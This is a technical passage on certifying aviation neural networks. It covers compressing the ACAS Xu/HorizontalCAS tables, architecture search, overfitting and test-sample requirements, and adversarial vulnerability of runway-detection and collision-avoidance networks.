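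The tables that these networks replace take up 40.6 MB for the horizontal system and 1.22 GB for the vertical one, according to Julian and Kochenderfer. The networks are therefore about eight and five times smaller. Christensen and colleagues compare the networks' totals with the 4 GiB required for ACAS X, a much larger system, which gives reductions of about 860 and 18 times.

Even this comparison is too favorable to the new system, because the original tables store a score for every advisory and the new system stores only which one is best. A plain list of best advisories, with one byte per grid point and no network, would need about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. It would be smaller than either safety net and just as accurate. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would shrink the vertical system to 20 MiB, but half a byte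 is enough to identify one of nine advisories, so the plain list for the vertical system would shrink to about 17 MiB.

A network might still save memory at full scale. ACAS Xu covers a range of speeds that HorizontalCAS fixes at a single value, and a comparable grid would have about 1.2 billion points for each network instead of 53,792. A list with one byte per point would then take over 1 GB per network. Nobody has shown how large a safety net would be at that scale, and Christensen and colleagues warn against using the sizes they report as an estimate.

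One or two poor networks may also be raising the vertical average. In the sweep, the typical vertical network left ten to a hundred times fewer errors than the typical horizontal one, yet the final vertical system stores 2.23% of its points and the horizontal one 0.35%. A few bad networks could explain this, since they raise an average much more than a median. If eight of the nine vertical networks were perfect, the ninth would have to be wrong at 20% of its points. Results for each network would show whether this is the cause and, if so, which networks to retrain.

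### Between the grid points

The guarantee of 100% agreement holds because the developer has checked every grid point and stored every error. In flight, the system first rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point, so the network receives only inputs that the developer has checked.

Rounding can place an intruder far from its measured position. The horizontal grid has range values at 40,000 and 48,000 feet, so the system treats an intruder at 43,900 feet as if it were at 40,000. Bearings are 9 degrees apart, so rounding at 40,000 feet can shift the intruder sideways by about 3,100 feet. The grid is much finer at close range, but near the midpoint between two grid values, a tiny change in a measurement can still switch the advisory, even if the system reproduces the table exactly.

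Christensen and colleagues say that rounding departs from the original tables, which they say interpolate between scores. Julian and colleagues say that the table uses the nearest grid point. If so, rounding reproduces the original behaviour, including its flaws. Rounding also gives up a possible advantage of the network, since Julian and colleagues credit the network's smooth outputs between grid points with avoiding some simulated near collisions that the table did not avoid.

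Damour and colleagues avoided rounding by dividing the inputs into boxes bounded by neighbouring grid values. For each box, a verification tool checked whether the table allowed every advisory the network could give anywhere in that box, and any box that failed went into the stored table. This method covers the space between grid points, but they applied it only to zero time to loss of vertical separation and one fixed speed for each aircraft, which still required 304,000 boxes. The DLR study covers all the time values in HorizontalCAS but checks only points.

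With either method, the choice of architecture affects only how much memory the system needs. If the network had collapsed to a single advisory, the system would still be correct, but its stored table would be very large. Both methods work only because the inputs are few enough to check. The small taxiing network's image has 128 pixels, but with 256 brightness levels per pixel there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible images, and no table lists the right answers for them.

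### Automated architecture search

The DLR team tried every combination on a short list. Architecture search automates the choice when there are too many combinations to try. *Searching Neural Architectures for Sensor Nodes on IoT Gateways* (2025) describes its main parts:

1. **The search space** is the set of networks that the developer allows. The rules can apply to single layers, to repeated groups of layers called cells, or to both.
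2. **The search strategy** decides which candidates to try. Some methods produce variations on the best candidates so far, and others train a second network to propose new ones.
3. **The evaluation** gives each candidate a score, usually its accuracy on the validation set.
4. **The hardware limits** exclude candidates that would not fit the target device.

As a formula, the search looks for the architecture A that maximises a score Γ(A) while staying within the available memory:

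RAM(A) ≤ RAM limit and Flash(A) ≤ flash limit

Flash memory holds the weights, and RAM holds the signals passing between layers. Each final HorizontalCAS network has 21,105 weights and biases, which take up 84 kB at four bytes each. A network of this size would not fit in 64 kB of flash, but it would if the developer stored each weight in a single byte.

The number of possible architectures grows quickly as layers and options are added. With five layers, and a choice of five widths and three activation functions for each, there are 15⁵, or 759,375, architectures. Some searches take tens of thousands of hours on specialised hardware. Newer methods save time by letting candidates share weights or by predicting how fast a network will run instead of measuring it. *Onboard Optimization and Learning* (2025) describes one such method that cut the search from days to hours.

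The network that an architecture search selects depends on the score used to compare candidates. Suppose one taxiing network has an error of 2 in each of three daytime conditions and 16 at night, and another has 4 in each daytime condition and 12 at night. A search by average error would choose the first, which averages 5.5 against 6, while a search by error in the worst condition would choose the second. Memory limits can also lead a search towards deep, narrow networks, which are more likely to collapse, unless the developer sets a minimum width.

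### Whether the search reduces overfitting

Bello and colleagues list architecture search among the methods for improving performance on new data. They cite several tools but don't test whether any reduces overfitting. The DLR sweep can't provide evidence on this either, because the aim was for the networks to memorise the table.

The claim has some logic, because a hardware limit favours smaller networks, which have less capacity to memorise chance details in the training images. But a developer can get that benefit without a search, by choosing a smaller network. The search also adds a new way to overfit, because it picks whichever candidate happens to do best on the validation set.

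Suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true error rate of 5%, and the developer tests them on the same 2,000 validation images. Each should make about 100 mistakes, but the count varies by chance. If the candidates' mistakes are independent, the candidate with the fewest will make only about 70, an apparent error rate of 3.5%. It will look better than the others even though all the candidates are equally good. Real candidates tend to fail on the same images, which makes the effect smaller.

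Hoeffding's inequality limits how far chance can mislead the developer. For a single network tested on n independent samples, each either right or wrong,

P(measured error differs from true error by more than ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

To be within 0.01 with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, which requires n = ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400 samples. When the developer picks the best of k networks, the measurement has to be reliable for all of them, since any one might win. Dividing the 5% risk equally among them gives

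n = ln(2k/0.05) / (2ε²)

| Networks compared | Validation samples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18,400 |
| 1,000 | 53,000 |
| 100,000 | 76,000 |
| 759,375 | 86,100 |

The number rises slowly, so a developer with enough independent images can run a large search. But 53,000 frames from 100 approaches provide much less evidence than 53,000 independent samples. The formula covers the worst case, so a smaller set may be enough in practice.

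The number of candidates, k, can be larger than the number of networks trained. If a developer trains 1,000 networks for 100 epochs each and keeps the best epoch of the best network, the choice is among 100,000 sets of weights. If the search uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, a safe calculation has to count every network the search could have reached, including those it never trained. With one fixed training run per architecture, k is then the number of architectures in the whole search space, as in the last row.

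A separate test set avoids most of this. If the developer runs only the chosen network on it, and only once, k is 1 again. But if the result is disappointing and the developer starts another search, the test set has influenced the choice and become a second validation set.

The DLR team also kept the best of five runs, but this did not bias their result because they tested every network on all the grid points, which gave its true error on the grid.

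### What an assessor can reconstruct

Apart from the DLR sweep, recent aerospace examples come mostly from spacecraft. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026) covers networks that detect faults from a satellite's own measurements. Where reliability is critical, it favours optimising proven architectures over searching for new ones. An assessor would probably find an optimised version of a proven architecture easier to review, since the developer has to justify only the changes.

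*Deployment-Aligned Low-Precision Neural Architecture Search for Spaceborne Edge AI* (2026) points out that most architecture searches that account for hardware train and compare candidates at full precision, then convert the winner to the lower-precision numbers that the device uses. The conversion can change the ranking. For example, a candidate with 4.0% error might rise to 6.0% after conversion, while one with 4.2% rises only to 4.4%. The developer would then have rejected the better network, and the search record would contain scores for full-precision networks that are never flown.

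Some tools make the record easier to follow. *elasticAI.explorer* (Maman, Hettstedt and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for small devices in general. The developer describes the search space in a text file, and the tool generates the networks from it and builds programs to measure them on the real device. An assessor can see from that file which architectures the developer allowed, but not how many candidates the developer trained or how often anyone looked at the validation results. Without these numbers, the assessor cannot judge how far to trust the winning score. The developer would also have to keep the random starting values, the version of the data and the scores of all the rejected candidates.

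Bello and colleagues ask whether automated machine learning, which includes architecture search, can be relied on to speed up certification, and leave the question open. For the collision system, the assessor hardly needs a record of the designs tried, because it makes no difference how many there were if every advisory matches the original table. Christensen and colleagues released their networks, stored tables and code. At the speeds they report, checking all 38.6 million grid points would take about half an hour on their desktop processor, compared with 346 hours of training. For a camera network, the assessor can check only a sample of images, so the number of designs tried is part of the evidence.

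## Overfitting and the amount of test data needed to detect it

A developer can test a camera-based neural network on only a sample of images, and must estimate from that sample how often the network will be wrong on other images. The training images give an error rate that is too low, because the network's weights were fitted to them. A fair estimate requires new images, and the low failure rates that matter in aviation require a very large number of them.

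### The generalisation gap

The training error is the average error on the training examples. The true error is the average error over every input the network could receive in its stated conditions, with common inputs counting for more than rare ones. The difference between them is the generalisation gap:

generalisation gap = true error − training error

A network that is wrong on 1% of its training images and 6% of all possible images is overfitting, with a gap of 5 percentage points between the two error rates. A network that is wrong on 6% of both has no gap but may be underfitting, meaning that it has learned too little even about the training images.

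Balduzzi and colleagues published the loss curves from four successive attempts to train the network that finds the runway in Daedalean's landing system:

1. The training loss fell steadily while the validation loss rose, a clear case of overfitting.
2. The team used a simpler network and more augmentation (altered copies of the training images). Both losses now fell, but they ended higher than before, with a fairly large gap between them.
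3. A schedule for changing the learning rate during training narrowed the gap. The validation loss levelled off short of the target and then began to rise.
4. With still more augmentation and a lower learning rate, the two curves almost coincided and the loss reached its target.

Matching training and validation curves are reassuring only if the validation images differ enough from the training images. The team tested this on a second network, which measures the runway's outline in a cropped image. They trained it on about 85% of a dataset of over 200,000 labelled real images from 14 airports and over 30,000 synthetic ones. Each validation set had about 2,000 images. The table shows the error after 275 epochs in the height of the vanishing point, where the runway's sides would meet if extended.

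| Validation images | Median error (pixels) | Error exceeded by 5% of images (pixels) | Errors within the network's own predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.5 | 4.8 | 88% |
| Real frames picked at random | 1.6 | 16.8 | 73% |
| New approaches, Buochs | 1.0 | 15.9 | 81% |
| New approaches, Florida | 1.3 | 6.4 | 54% |
| New approaches, Brno | 6.2 | 52.8 | 23% |
| Runways absent from training | 16.8 | 292.4 | 23% |

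Some of the randomly picked frames came a fraction of a second before or after a training frame. A developer who tested only on randomly picked frames would have expected a median error of 1.6 pixels, but the median error at a new runway was ten times that. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network memorised some aspects of the training runways.

The network's overconfidence on new runways, shown in the last column, is just as worrying. The network also predicts how uncertain each answer is, and if those predictions were right, about 68% of errors would fall within one predicted standard deviation. On new runways, where its errors were largest, only 23% did.

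The flight tests in Florida did not establish how well the system works on new runways. The team flew 18 approaches and judged that the system performed well, but they had already collected data from more than 40 approaches in the area for development. At least 29 of these were to runways later used in the tests.

### Two faults that look like overfitting

A network can pass a fair test and still do badly in service, because its data missed part of the operational design domain or because conditions have changed since. Both look like overfitting from the cockpit. The total shortfall splits into three parts:

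service error − training error = (A − training error) + (B − A) + (service error − B)

Suppose a network's error is 1% on its training data and 12% in service, and its true error is 3% in the conditions that the training data cover and 8% over the whole operational design domain. Of the 11-point increase from training to service, overfitting then accounts for 2 points, conditions missing from the training data for 5, and changed conditions for 4.

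In *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, He, Yu and colleagues used a flight simulator to test a camera-based taxiing system whose developers had trained its network on images from 9 a.m. The success rate was fairly high from 9 a.m. until about 1 p.m., then dropped sharply when the wing began to cast a shadow on the runway. A test on new 9 a.m. images would not have revealed this failure, because those images would have lacked the shadow.

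Fremont and colleagues' retraining of TaxiNet supports the same conclusion. More varied training images alone cut runway departures by more than half, though the aircraft still left the runway in about one of every 26 runs.

Developers can look for missing conditions in their data before training. Balduzzi and colleagues divided each of three position measurements into ten intervals, which gives 1,000 boxes, and found data in about 700 of them. Most of the empty boxes were positions too dangerous to fly on purpose. The data also included too little bad weather, no runways wider than 50 metres and no desert backgrounds.

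Conditions can change on the aircraft itself, such as when dirt or an insect sticks to the camera lens. He and colleagues imitated this by pasting a black square, 10 pixels wide, onto the camera image. In most positions the square made little difference, but near the horizon or the front wheel it badly disrupted the steering. Tests on clean images could not have predicted this, so the aircraft also needs a way to detect a dirty lens in flight.

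Whether a network's failure at a new airport counts as overfitting or missing data depends on how the developer defines the domain. If the domain lists 14 airports by name, a fifteenth is outside it, and a failure there counts as missing data. If the domain covers all runways of a certain type, a network that does well only at those 14 airports has overfitted to a sample of 14, even if it was trained on 200,000 images.

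### What the theoretical bounds promise

Learning theory provides upper bounds on the generalisation gap that need no test data. Under a typical bound, the gap is smaller than ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and ε shrinks as the training set grows. Here δ is the maximum chance that an unlucky choice of training data makes the bound false, not a failure rate in flight.

The oldest such bounds use the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d. This is the largest number of examples that a type of network could classify correctly however somebody labelled them. For a straight line separating points on a sheet of paper, d is 3. For a network trained on n examples, one standard bound is

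gap ≤ √( (8/n) × [d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)] )

where e is about 2.718. The small collision networks have 2,830 weights and biases. If an image classifier of that size had d = 2,830, which is probably too low, a guaranteed gap of 5 points with δ = 0.05 would take about 110 million training images. For the taxiing network with two million parameters and 100,000 images, the bound is above 100% and therefore says nothing.

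These bounds depend on what the network could learn rather than what it did learn. When researchers randomly shuffled the labels of a set of photos, standard image networks reached almost zero training error. With ten equally common classes, the true error on shuffled labels is 90%. A bound based only on the architecture has to allow for that 90-point gap even when the labels are correct.

PAC-Bayes bounds take the trained weights into account. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The developer chooses a spread of possible weights, P, before seeing the data. After training, the developer describes a second spread, Q, around the trained weights. The bound is

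true error ≤ training error + √( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / (2n) )

Both errors are averages over networks drawn at random from Q, and KL is the divergence introduced earlier for generated images. If many slightly different weights work equally well, Q can be wide, which keeps KL small. With 100,000 images and δ = 0.05, a KL of 500 limits the gap between the two errors to 5 percentage points, while a KL of 50,000 limits it to 50.

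This is an improvement, but the guarantee covers a network whose weights are drawn at random, while an aircraft uses one fixed set. The guarantees are also still loose. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a bound, based on how far a network can be compressed, that guarantees just over 5% accuracy for an image network with a measured accuracy of 65%. They recommend using such bounds to spot an overly complex design, and a large test set to measure performance.

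Both kinds of bound assume that the training examples are drawn independently from the conditions of use. If all the data came from midday, neither kind guarantees anything about performance in a dusk landing.

### How a network can fit noise and still generalise

In many deep networks, the true error falls as the model grows, rises once the model has enough weights to fit chance details, then falls again as the model gets larger still, a pattern called double descent. The traditional view includes only the first fall and the rise. A linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, shows how double descent can happen.

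Suppose the model trains on 100 examples whose labels contain random noise. With fewer than 100 weights it cannot fit them all exactly. With more than 100, many settings fit exactly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest weights. For random inputs that follow a normal distribution, the noise adds the following error on new data:

| Number of weights | Added error, as a multiple of the noise variance |
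|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

With about 100 weights, hardly any settings fit the data, and those that do need extreme weights to reproduce the noise. With 1,000 weights, the noise is spread across all of them and barely affects a new prediction. The table covers only the effect of noise, but the solution with the smallest weights also misses part of the real pattern, so a larger model is not always better. It is less clear how far this explanation applies to deep networks.

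Neither the number of weights nor a training error of zero shows whether a network has overfitted, so an assessor has to test it on data that wasn't used in training.

### How many trials a failure rate needs

Suppose a network fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

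(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Showing that the failure rate is below 0.001 takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.00001 takes 300,000. Each failure increases the number of trials needed. With one failure in n trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below 0.001 takes about 4,700 trials. With two failures, it takes about 6,300.

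A network that only just meets the requirement, with a true failure rate of exactly 0.001, has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 3,000 trials without a failure. A network with a tenth of that failure rate has a 74% chance, and one with a hundredth has a 97% chance. Developers therefore need either a network that fails much less often than the requirement allows or a longer test that permits some failures.

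The next table applies the rule to landings. It uses Daedalean's figure of about 90 seconds for an approach.

| Permitted failures | Approaches needed, with no failures | Flying time with the runway in view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 75 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 750 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 7,500 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | About 8,600 years |

In the analysis by Durand and colleagues, the second row is the limit for failing to detect the runway and the last row is the limit for a wrong pitch angle. A well-funded programme could fly enough to collect the test data required for the second row, but nobody can fly enough for the last.

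### Why frames are not trials

A developer might hope to get 30,000 trials from 100 approaches by counting each of 300 frames per approach. The frames are not independent, though. If low sun hides the threshold markings in one frame, it probably hides them in the next hundred. For estimating an average error rate, the effective number of trials is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number of frames, m is the number per approach, and ρ is the correlation between the errors in two frames of the same approach.

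| Correlation ρ | Effective number of trials in 30,000 frames |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 0.01 | 7,500 |
| 0.1 | 970 |
| 0.5 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between frames from the same approach removes three quarters of the evidence. If the failures that matter last for a whole approach, 30,000 failure-free frames from 100 approaches support only the limit for 100 trials, which is a failure rate of up to 3%. The approaches may not be independent either. If all 100 were at five airports, the number of independent trials for estimating performance on new runways is closer to five.

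Balduzzi and colleagues measured how long errors persist and found correlation times of 2.7 to 3.5 seconds. On that basis, a 90-second approach would contain about 26 to 33 independent measurements, compared with one in the worst case. But their calculation first subtracts each approach's average error, so it leaves out any error that lasts the whole approach. They also measured the correlation times on approaches in the training set. The count of 26 to 33 is therefore better read as an upper limit on the number of independent measurements in one approach.

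The same problem affects their performance guarantee. Instead of counting failures, they measured the size of each error, which extracts more information from each image. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average error on n independent images is within

5.8 × σ/√n

of the true average, at the very high confidence they chose. They expressed errors as multiples of the network's predicted standard deviation, assumed that σ was below 5 and set n at one million. That gives a margin of 0.029. They had not collected a million test images, which would have taken 46 hours of flight with a runway in view and about six weeks' work by 20 annotators. To illustrate the method, they assumed that such a test would give the same results as the validation images, and they left out one runway with biased errors.

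At 540 frames per approach, a million frames is about 1,850 approaches. If each approach counted as one trial, the margin would rise from 0.029 to 0.67, more than twice the largest average error reported in the paper. The normal distribution is also least reliable for the rare large errors that could cause an accident, and the paper's plots depart from it mainly at the extremes.

### How system design closes the difference

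Since no test can show a failure rate of one in a billion, designers design the system so that the network does not have to meet that figure alone. In the hazard analysis by Balduzzi and colleagues, undetected wrong guidance during an autonomous landing is rated catastrophic. If another system detects the error, the rating drops to minor, because the aircraft can abandon the approach or land by another method.

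The probability that matters is then a product:

P(undetected wrong guidance) = P(network wrong) × P(monitor misses it, given that the network is wrong)

If the network is wrong on one approach in 1,000 and the monitor misses one wrong answer in 1,000, an undetected wrong answer occurs on one approach in a million. Adding another independent check with the same miss rate would reduce that to one in a billion. Testing each part separately takes thousands of trials, instead of the billions needed to test the whole system.

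The second factor, the monitor's miss rate, is hard to establish. To show that the monitor misses at most one wrong answer in 1,000, the developer needs 3,000 cases in which the network was wrong and the monitor caught it. If the network gives one wrong answer per 1,000 approaches, collecting those cases takes three million approaches. Developers can create the cases artificially by feeding the monitor false runway positions, but then they have to argue that these resemble real failures. This is easier to argue for a monitor that uses radio signals or satellite positions than for one that uses a second camera, because low sun would blind both cameras at once.

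Some designs use the network's own predicted uncertainty as a warning. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) presents such a landing pipeline and describes it as a step towards certification. These designs have to overcome the problem seen in the Daedalean results, where predictions on new runways were far too confident.

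Daedalean's system also uses a filter that combines successive frames with a model of how the aircraft moves, so one bad frame has little effect. Averaging 18 frames, or three seconds at six frames a second, would cut random error to about a quarter if the errors were independent. If the same error persists for all three seconds, averaging doesn't reduce it. The team assumed independent errors when it simulated the filter, although it had measured the correlation between them.

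Trials are much easier to run for collision avoidance. Julian and colleagues were able to run 10 million simulated encounters for each version of their system because the network's inputs are a few numbers that a simulator can produce exactly. The results still depend on how accurate the assumptions about intruder flight are. For a camera-based system, the simulator must also reproduce the camera's images accurately.

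### Training on synthetic images and testing on real ones

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel trained a network to find airport signs. They rendered images of four airports in a flight simulator, kept 500, and split them at random into 55% for training, 15% for validation and 30% for testing. They also labelled about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. The requirement was a precision above 95%.

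The network reached 99% on the validation images but at first did worse on the test images. The team investigated the failures, corrected badly placed labels and enlarged the data set in steps from 100 images to 500 until the network passed the test. Its final precision on the synthetic and real test images combined was above 99%.

This is weak evidence about real airports. Even if the network made no errors on fifty real images, a failure rate of up to 5.8% would remain plausible. Showing the required 95% success rate would take 59 real images without a failure. The combined figure also doesn't show how the network performed on the real images alone. The random split probably put pictures of the same signs into both the training and test sets, and the team added data until the test passed, which turned the test set into a second validation set.

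Another weakness is that Dmitriev and colleagues define precision as the number of correctly detected signs divided by the number of signs present, which most researchers would call recall. This measure does not count false alarms, so a network that drew boxes all over the picture could score 100% on images that contain signs. However, the study aimed to demonstrate a certification process for a low-criticality pilot aid, and they say that full testing on real images was not the goal.

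The Daedalean table above gives a more direct comparison, though that network was trained on both synthetic and real images. Its median error was 0.5 pixels on new synthetic images, 1.6 on randomly picked real frames and 16.8 on new real runways. A test on synthetic images alone would have understated the error at a new runway by a factor of more than 30. Unrealistic rendering may explain only part of this gap, because the synthetic test images may have shown the same simulated runways as the training images. Splitting the data by airport, as Bougacha and colleagues did for their landing data, prevents that overlap but doesn't correct for unrealistic rendering.

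### Remedies and what each assumes

More varied training data is the most dependable remedy for overfitting, if it varies in the right way. A few hundred frames from each of 20 new airports might reduce the error on new runways much more than another 10,000 frames from a familiar airport would.

Augmentation creates variety from existing images by changing their brightness, rotating them or shifting the viewpoint. Daedalean's team used it to turn about 200,000 images into roughly 100 million training samples. The method relies on the developer being able to work out how each change affects the right answer, and on the altered images resembling real ones. Random rotation gave Daedalean's network a slight bias on level approaches, because the altered images showed every angle of bank, whereas aircraft nearly always approach with level wings. Mirroring is also risky if the network uses runway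 numbers, because it makes them unreadable.

Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, equal to a small number λ times the sum of the squared weights. With learning rate η, each update becomes

w ← (1 − 2ηλ)w − η × gradient

Weight decay relies on smaller weights giving a smoother function, which is only roughly true. The two-weight network in the earlier example had weights of 2 and 0.5, but weights of 1 and 1 would give exactly the same outputs with less than half the penalty. Weight decay can also weaken what the network learns about rare conditions. A weight that matters only for wet runways shrinks at every update but gets a useful gradient only when a wet runway appears in the batch. With η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, it loses about 63% of its size over 1,000 updates without a wet runway.

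During training, dropout sets each hidden unit's output to zero with probability q and divides the other outputs by 1 − q to keep the average signal the same. Units therefore cannot rely on any particular other unit, which makes it harder for the network to memorise single images. Dropout assumes that a layer has spare units. In the very small networks that suit formal proofs, it may remove capacity that the task needs.

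Early stopping keeps the weights from the epoch with the lowest validation loss. It works if the validation images resemble those in service. If they are instead frames adjacent to the training frames, the validation loss can keep falling while the network memorises the runways, and training stops too late. In some networks the validation loss rises for a while before falling again, so stopping at the first rise may be too early.

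A test set held by an independent team can reveal overfitting, though it does not reduce it. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023), from the company Xwing, calls for an independent party to collect the certification data. At a minimum, it asks for separate flights and a way to verify that no certification image was used in training. It also suggests error limits for particular conditions, such as a nearby intruder in good visibility, because one overall score can hide a weakness.

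They also propose adding new data to both the training and test sets whenever somebody finds a weakness. This improves the network, but the test images that exposed the weakness have then influenced the design, so confirming the repair requires images from new flights. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, allow a developer to evaluate several models on the test set, but warn that doing so without careful control can invalidate the guarantees. In the 3,000-trial test, a network at the limit of 0.001 has a 5% chance of passing. If a developer submits five such networks, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 25%.

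### When memorising is the aim

The opposite of most of this advice applies to the collision network. If the system rounds its inputs to the grid, every input the network receives was in its training data. If every point is also weighted equally, the training error equals the true error and the generalisation gap is zero. A larger network and longer training are desirable if they reduce the errors. Weight decay and dropout would probably only make the fit worse. Holding back 20% of the table as a test set would remove answers from the training data that the network is supposed to store.

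Exact copying also copies any mistakes in the table. The developer still has to test the table itself, for example in simulated encounters.

The amount of testing needed also changes, because every grid point can be checked. A random sample of 300,000 points with no failures would show, with 95% confidence, that at most one point in 100,000 is wrong, which still allows up to 386 wrong advisories among the 38.6 million points. The half-hour check of every point, described earlier, finds every wrong advisory.

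## Adversarial vulnerability and adversarial training

A network can pass a large, independent test and still give a wrong output when someone changes its input very slightly. The test measures the network's error rate on typical images, but an attacker searches many possible changes for the most harmful one.

### How small changes add up

Suppose a network has a single layer and no activation function, so its output is just a weighted sum of its inputs. The weights have an average size of 0.1, ignoring their signs. An attacker changes each input by 0.01, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every change then pushes the output the same way, and the total movement is

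number of inputs × 0.1 × 0.01

The output changes by 10 when the network has 10,000 inputs, as for a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, but by only 0.005 when it has five, about as many as a collision-avoidance network has.

This comparison exaggerates the difference because layers with more inputs usually have smaller weights. The rule given earlier for starting weights sets their variance to 2/n for a layer with n inputs. The table compares the two cases and also shows the typical effect of changing each input by 0.01 in a random direction.

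| Inputs | Worst case, weights of size 0.1 | Worst case, starting weights | Random changes, starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (HorizontalCAS) | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.014 |
| 128 (small taxiing network) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.1 | 0.014 |
| 216,000 (large taxiing network) | 216 | 5.2 | 0.014 |

A neural network that processes camera images can tolerate sensor noise well and still be very vulnerable to an attacker. The effects of random changes to its inputs mostly cancel out, however many inputs there are, but an attacker can choose changes whose effects add up.

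Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, compared random changes with changes chosen to do the most harm, using a network that reads handwritten digits with 99.3% accuracy on unaltered images. They changed each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and checked whether any output moved by more than 0.05. The outputs stayed within that limit for 85.6% of the images under random changes, but for only 0.5% under the harmful ones. A change of 0.3 is easy to see, so the result doesn't show that invisible changes are enough to push the outputs past the limit.

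A ReLU network is linear only until a unit switches on or off, so the gradient at the original image poorly predicts the effect of larger changes. The linear approximation also makes the collision network look safer than it is, because a score change of 0.005 can switch the advisory where the two best scores differ by 0.002.

### Why training produces this weakness

Researchers disagree about the cause of adversarial vulnerability. One explanation is the near-linearity just described. Developers choose activation functions such as ReLU because gradients pass through them easily, but these functions also make networks close to linear around most inputs, so small changes to the input add up. This explains why attacks that follow the gradient work, but not why training settles on weights that make the network vulnerable to such changes.

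A second explanation is that the network relies on patterns that predict the right answer but can be reversed by a small change. Suppose a network must decide whether a picture shows a runway. The painted threshold markings give the right answer 95% of the time. The picture also contains 10,000 faint clues in the texture. Each clue is 0.03 higher on average when there is a runway and 0.03 lower when there isn't, but it varies by about 1 from picture to picture. One such clue is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 varies by only 0.01, so it gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore makes the network rely more on the faint clues than on the markings. An attacker who shifts each clue by 0.06 reverses the average and reduces accuracy to 0.1%, although the same shift hardly affects the markings.

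Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT tested this idea in 2019. They altered pictures slightly so that an ordinary network misclassified them, then labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. A picture of a dog labelled "cat" still looked like a dog to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures classified unaltered ones far better than chance, so the alterations must have carried real information about the categories.

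The third explanation is a shortage of data. With few examples, every weight contains some random error. On ordinary inputs these errors mostly cancel, like the random changes in the table, but an attacker can choose a change that lines up with all of them. More examples would shrink the errors. Some evidence supports this explanation, since the best results on public benchmarks come from training on millions of additional generated images.

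The explanations can all be partly true, but they point to different remedies. Collecting more runway images helps if the weights are noisy. If the faint clues are real, the new images will contain them too, and the developer has to change what training rewards. *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), by engineers from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and other members of the American aerospace research institute AVSI, raises a related concern. If a tiny change can mislead a network, the network may be responding to quite different features from those a person would use, and natural changes could then mislead it too.

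### Who could alter an aircraft's inputs

An outsider could most easily tamper with the scene in front of the camera, for example by painting a pattern or laying a printed sheet near a runway. This attacker controls only a small part of the picture but can change that part a great deal. In the linear example with 10,000 pixels, a pattern that covers 1% of the picture and changes each pixel by 0.5 moves the output by 5, half as much as changing every pixel by 0.01. From ten times as far away, the pattern covers a hundredth of the area, or one pixel, and the effect drops to 0.05.

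Changing every pixel separately is much less realistic, because the attacker would need access to the data between the camera and the network. An attacker with that access could instead replace the picture with an old recording.

For collision avoidance, the exposed input is the position that other aircraft broadcast by radio, usually through ADS-B. ADS-B messages are neither encrypted nor authenticated, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can report an aircraft that isn't there. Collision avoidance systems can check the broadcast against a distance they measure themselves if the other aircraft replies to their signals. A false position would mislead the original table as badly as the network. Better training cannot prevent this, because the network is responding correctly to the false position it receives.

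An attacker could also tamper with the training data, which AVSI calls a poisoning attack. For example, the attacker might put an unusual marking in some images and label them with a false runway position. The trained network would perform normally until the marking appeared, so tests without the marking would not detect the problem. AVSI considers frozen networks naturally more resistant than those that keep learning in service, but warns that periodic retraining on new data can reopen the risk. Forsberg and colleagues judge the risk of attacks during training to be low if the developer follows a proper learning assurance process.

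That judgement depends on someone being able to inspect the data. In *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (Li, Angelov and colleagues, 2024), five simulated sites jointly train a runway network and share only some of the weights. Each site keeps its images private, so nobody at the centre could check them for tampering.

The methods available to an attacker also depend on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network and can calculate its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe the network's outputs, or build a substitute network and hope that the same pattern works on both. AVSI warns that public software and training data make white-box attacks easier. That warning is relevant to much of the research described so far, since the FAA runway study used a public model and the DLR team released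 its collision networks.

### Digital tests on runway networks

Li and colleagues tested their runway network on images from the first version of the landing data set used earlier. They altered each test image with seven attack methods and measured the average error over six quantities, including the distance along the track, the pitch and the roll.

| Test images | Error without attack | Error under attack |
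|---|---|---|
| 2,221 synthetic | 19.5% | 21.4% |
| 103 real | 26.3% | 29.0% |

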